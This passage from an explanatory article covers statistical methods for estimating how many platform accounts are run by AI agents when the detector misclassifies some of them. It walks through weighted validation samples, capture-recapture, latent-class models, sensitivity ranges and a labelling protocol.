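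If the sample contains no missed cases, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. Tang and colleagues calculate an upper limit instead. If the group labelled 500 unflagged accounts and found no agents, there could still be up to about 670 agents among the 91,400.

The detector's score can also guide sampling within the unflagged group. Tang and colleagues first label a random pilot sample, then divide the remaining patients by predicted risk and sample more from the groups where the pilot suggests extra labels would reduce uncertainty most. They change the design only if the expected gain justifies it.

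Suppose 10,000 of the example platform's unflagged accounts score just below the detector's threshold and a quarter of them are agents, while the other 81,400 include 1,600 agents. Taking about 140 of the 500 labels from the first group and 360 from the second would improve the estimate's precision as much as labelling about 235 more accounts at random. The gain would be small if the missed agents were spread evenly over the scores. Some of the lowest-scoring accounts still need to be labelled, because a well-disguised agent may be among them.

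*Counting the Uncounted* concentrated its search for missed cases near the threshold. The researchers read 1,446 crash reports that the first filter had passed over, including all those to which the model assigned at least a 10% chance of mentioning a pregnancy. They found no pregnancies and calculated that at most about 133 reports had been missed statewide, compared with a total of 5,467. But this limit covers only reports with uncertain model scores. A similar limit for AI agents could leave out the best-disguised agents.

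The weights also multiply labelling mistakes. If the group mislabels 2% of the people in its unflagged sample as agents, it adds about ten false agents, which represent about 1,750 after weighting and lower measured sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.51. The group should therefore use its strongest evidence to label the unflagged accounts. It should recheck the accounts it labelled agents and a random selection of those it labelled human, since rechecking only the agents could remove false ones but would not find any it had missed.

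### Accounts that someone else chose to check

These weights are reliable because the group set the sampling rates itself. Often, though, a platform's moderators have chosen which accounts to check by their own criteria. Researchers can then estimate each account's probability of being checked from the detector's result and the account's visible traits. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025), a tutorial, describes how to do this with logistic regression.

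An older method by Begg and Greenes, which *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* explains, fills in the missing labels instead. If 70% of the checked accounts with a given result and set of traits are agents, the method assumes that 70% of the unchecked ones are too. Both approaches require that, among accounts with the same result and traits, agents are no more likely than people to be checked.

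Samples drawn from user complaints can easily violate this condition. Suppose moderators check 500 unflagged accounts that users have reported and find that 60 are agents. If the group treats these 500 as a random sample of unflagged accounts, it will estimate nearly 11,000 missed agents instead of 4,100. It will also estimate sensitivity at 0.35 and the share of agents at 16.9%.

A takedown list alone can't show a detector's sensitivity across the whole platform, because it includes only the agents the platform caught. If the platform checks only accounts the detector flags, every agent on the list will have been flagged, and measured sensitivity will be 100%. Weighting can't correct this, because the list includes no unflagged agents to weight.

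*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes such a list useful by adding a random sample. The researchers had reports of recurrent breast cancer among patients in the Atlanta area, and they also reviewed the medical records of 200 patients drawn at random. The random sample shows how often the list is wrong and how many cases it omits.

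Suppose the example platform has suspended 1,200 accounts as agents. A random sample of 2,000 of its 100,000 accounts contains 24 of those accounts, 20 of which really are agents, and another 180 agents that aren't on the list. The number of agents is then

(20 / 24) × 1,200 + 180 / 0.02 = 1,000 + 9,000 = 10,000.

The first term removes the list's mistakes, and the second scales up the number of agents the list missed. The group can also measure its detector's sensitivity on the 200 agents in the random sample.

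A second biased list can't replace the random sample. Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. The same method estimates the number of agents on a platform by multiplying the lengths of two lists and dividing by the number of agents on both. If a honeypot caught 1,000 of the platform's 10,000 agents and leaked refusals exposed 500, independent lists would share about 50 agents, giving the correct total of 10,000. But honeypots and leaked refusals both tend to expose agents with careless operators, so the lists would overlap more. If they shared 250 agents, the estimate would be only 2,000.

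### Reweighting agents from another setting

Agents that researchers run on a test site were never part of the platform's population, so they have no sampling rate, but researchers can weight them to resemble that population. Ackerman and colleagues combine the labelled cases with cases from the target population and fit a model that predicts from observed traits which set each case belongs to. They then weight each labelled case by its odds of belonging to the target. A case with a predicted chance of 75% gets a weight of 3 (0.75 / 0.25), and one with a chance of 20% gets 0.25.

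Weighting known agents is also difficult because the weights should make them resemble the platform's agents, but researchers can see only the traits of the platform's accounts, not which accounts are agents. For a visible trait such as language, researchers can avoid this problem by correcting each group of accounts separately.

Suppose the detector works much better in English than in other languages, and specificity is 0.97 in both groups.

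| | Accounts | Flagged | Sensitivity | Corrected number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60,000 | 5,650 | 0.80 | 5,000 |
| Other languages | 40,000 | 2,950 | 0.38 | 5,000 |

If 180 of the group's 200 known agents post in English, pooled sensitivity is 0.76 and the corrected share is 7.7%. Correcting the two language groups separately gives the true 10%, but the estimate for other languages is imprecise because it depends on the detector's results for only 20 agents.

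Weighting cannot correct for the absence of a type of agent from the sample. If all 200 known agents are declared, the group can weight them to match the platform's agents in language, posting times and length of posts, but it will have no evidence about disguised agents. The calculation will still produce a sensitivity that looks adjusted.

Having very few agents of a common type in the sample is almost as bad. Suppose four of the 200 are undeclared, and the group somehow knows that undeclared agents make up 80% of the platform's agents. Each of the four then accounts for 20% of the estimated sensitivity, so catching or missing one changes the estimate by 20 percentage points.

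*Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (Shen, Isenberg et al., 2025) sets out what such weighting requires. In its study of Alzheimer's disease, the most reliable diagnoses came from autopsies, which only some participants had agreed to. Every kind of participant must have had some chance of an autopsy, and the researchers must have modelled that chance correctly. Among participants with the same observed traits, those with and without the disease must also have been equally likely to be autopsied.

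The corresponding condition for sensitivity is that, among agents with the same observed traits, those the detector catches are no more likely to be labeled than those it misses. Disguise will often violate this condition, because disguised agents are harder both to label and to detect, and researchers can't observe the disguise. Shen and colleagues also assume that error rates are the same for everyone, which isn't true of the example detector.

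### Latent-class models

When researchers have several imperfect sources and none is accurate enough to treat as the truth, they can use a latent-class model to estimate the accuracy of each source at once from how often the sources agree. The "latent class" is the true status, which nobody observes.

In a well-known version that Hui and Walter published in 1980, researchers apply two tests to two populations. Suppose the group's detector and a team of annotators each classify the accounts on two platforms. The six unknowns are the detector's sensitivity and specificity, the annotators' sensitivity and specificity, and the share of agents on each platform. An account can get an "agent" label from both sources, the detector alone, the annotators alone, or neither. The shares of these four outcomes add up to 100%, so each platform provides three independent figures. Together the platforms provide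 six, enough to solve for the six unknowns.

The share of agents must differ between the platforms, while the error rates must be the same on both. The model also assumes conditional independence, meaning that among accounts with the same true status, a mistake by one source doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Sources that look for the same signs violate this assumption.

Suppose the annotators recognise 70% of agents and correctly label 95% of people. If they and the detector made independent mistakes, both would catch 41% of agents. Because they use similar signs, both actually catch 55%, the detector alone catches 4%, the annotators alone catch 15%, and both miss 26%. Their mistakes about people are independent. The model would give these results:

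| | True value | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's sensitivity | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Annotators' sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Share of agents on the first platform | 10% | 7.3% |
| Share of agents on the second platform | 30% | 21.8% |

The model attributes the extra agreement to the accuracy of both sources, so its estimate leaves out many of the agents that both miss. It also fits the figures exactly, so a test of fit wouldn't reveal the problem.

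More sources help only if their mistakes have different causes, as is likely with an owner's logs and an annotator's reading of the posts. Two detectors trained on the same data may miss the same agents. The latent class may also be something other than AI agents. If all the sources respond mainly to automation, the model will estimate how well they recognise automated accounts, including scripted bots. Latent-class models are therefore a useful check on several sources, but a poor replacement for a random sample with good labels.

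### Ranges when the error rates are unknown

If the group can't determine the error rates, it can show how much the result depends on them. For example, if sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95 and specificity is 0.97, the corrected share ranges from 6.1% to 11.9%. If specificity could be as high as 0.99, the upper end rises to 15.5%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity 0.97 | Specificity 0.98 | Specificity 0.99 |
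|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 11.9% | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| 0.70 | 8.4% | 9.7% | 11.0% |
| 0.95 | 6.1% | 7.1% | 8.1% |

Ordinary sampling error looks small in comparison. If the group treated 0.59 and 0.97 as exact, the 100,000 scanned accounts would give a 95% confidence interval from 9.7% to 10.3%. Allowing for the limited numbers of known agents and humans in the original validation sample widens the interval to between 7% and 13%. Unlike the range from 6.1% to 15.5%, both intervals assume that the labelled cases resemble those on the platform.

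The limits of the range are judgements, and the range isn't a confidence interval. A group that had tested its detector only on easily detected agents might choose 0.80 as its lowest plausible sensitivity and report an unjustifiably narrow range. The group could instead take the upper limit from declared agents and the lower limit from agents it has deliberately disguised. Even then, other operators' agents might be harder to detect than the disguised ones.

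Researchers who borrow error rates from another study should also include the uncertainty in those rates. Balanos, Yiannoutsos and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric Regression for Misclassified Competing Risks Data*, analyse East African HIV records in which many deaths appear as gaps in care. Each time they resample their data, they also draw a new set of plausible error rates. The method requires only the other study's estimates and a measure of their uncertainty, not its records. It still assumes that the rates apply to the new population, so they propose a separate sensitivity analysis for cases where the rates don't apply.

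The group can also calculate which error rates would overturn a claim. The claim that agents run at least 5% of accounts holds at any sensitivity if specificity is at least about 0.962. The claim that they run no more than 15% holds at a specificity of 0.97 if sensitivity is at least 0.40. Better evidence about people would therefore do more to support the first claim, and better evidence about disguised agents the second.

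### A protocol for a validation sample

A research group could combine these methods as follows.

1. **Fix the status to label.** Before drawing any accounts, the group writes down what counts as an agent. It also sets the unit and the period, and decides how to treat accounts that a person and an agent share.

2. **Sample by agent type and detector score.** The group first separates the types it can see, such as declared agents and accounts in different languages. It then divides each type by detector score and draws accounts at random from every part, including the lowest scores. It records how many accounts each part contains and how many it drew. On the example platform, a small sample of the 2,000 declared agents would be enough to check the declarations, leaving most of the labels for accounts without one.

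3. **Combine label sources.** Each account gets the strongest evidence available, and the group stores what each source concluded as well as the final label. It tests the detector separately on disguised agents that it runs itself, and uses those results only to help set a lower limit for sensitivity.

4. **Keep labels apart from the detector's features.** The group fixes the detector's version and threshold before labelling starts. Annotators don't see the scores and, where possible, use evidence that the detector doesn't. Before testing, the group removes signatures, credit lines, challenge pages and anything else that could reveal a label.

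5. **Date the sample.** Every label gets a date, and so does the detector's result for that account. If the group counts agents again later, it labels a small new random sample to check whether the error rates have changed.

6. **Report error rates by stratum.** For each part of the sample, the group publishes the number of accounts, agents, non-agents and unresolved cases, along with the weights. It gives error rates for each type of agent and non-agent, then the weighted overall rates with their confidence intervals and the range under other plausible rates.

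Unresolved cases need particular care when the weights are large. *Counting the Uncounted* left 15 reports unresolved and recalculated the error rates assuming the least favourable answer for each. Sensitivity hardly changed, but specificity fell from 1.000 to 0.971. If the group on the example platform couldn't resolve ten more of its 500 unflagged accounts, the estimated share of agents would range from 9.9%, with all ten counted as people, to 11.7%, with all ten counted as agents.

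Separate rates for each type also let readers update the result. If better evidence showed that 60% of the example platform's agents were undeclared, instead of 80%, readers could recalculate the overall sensitivity as 0.68 without labelling more accounts.
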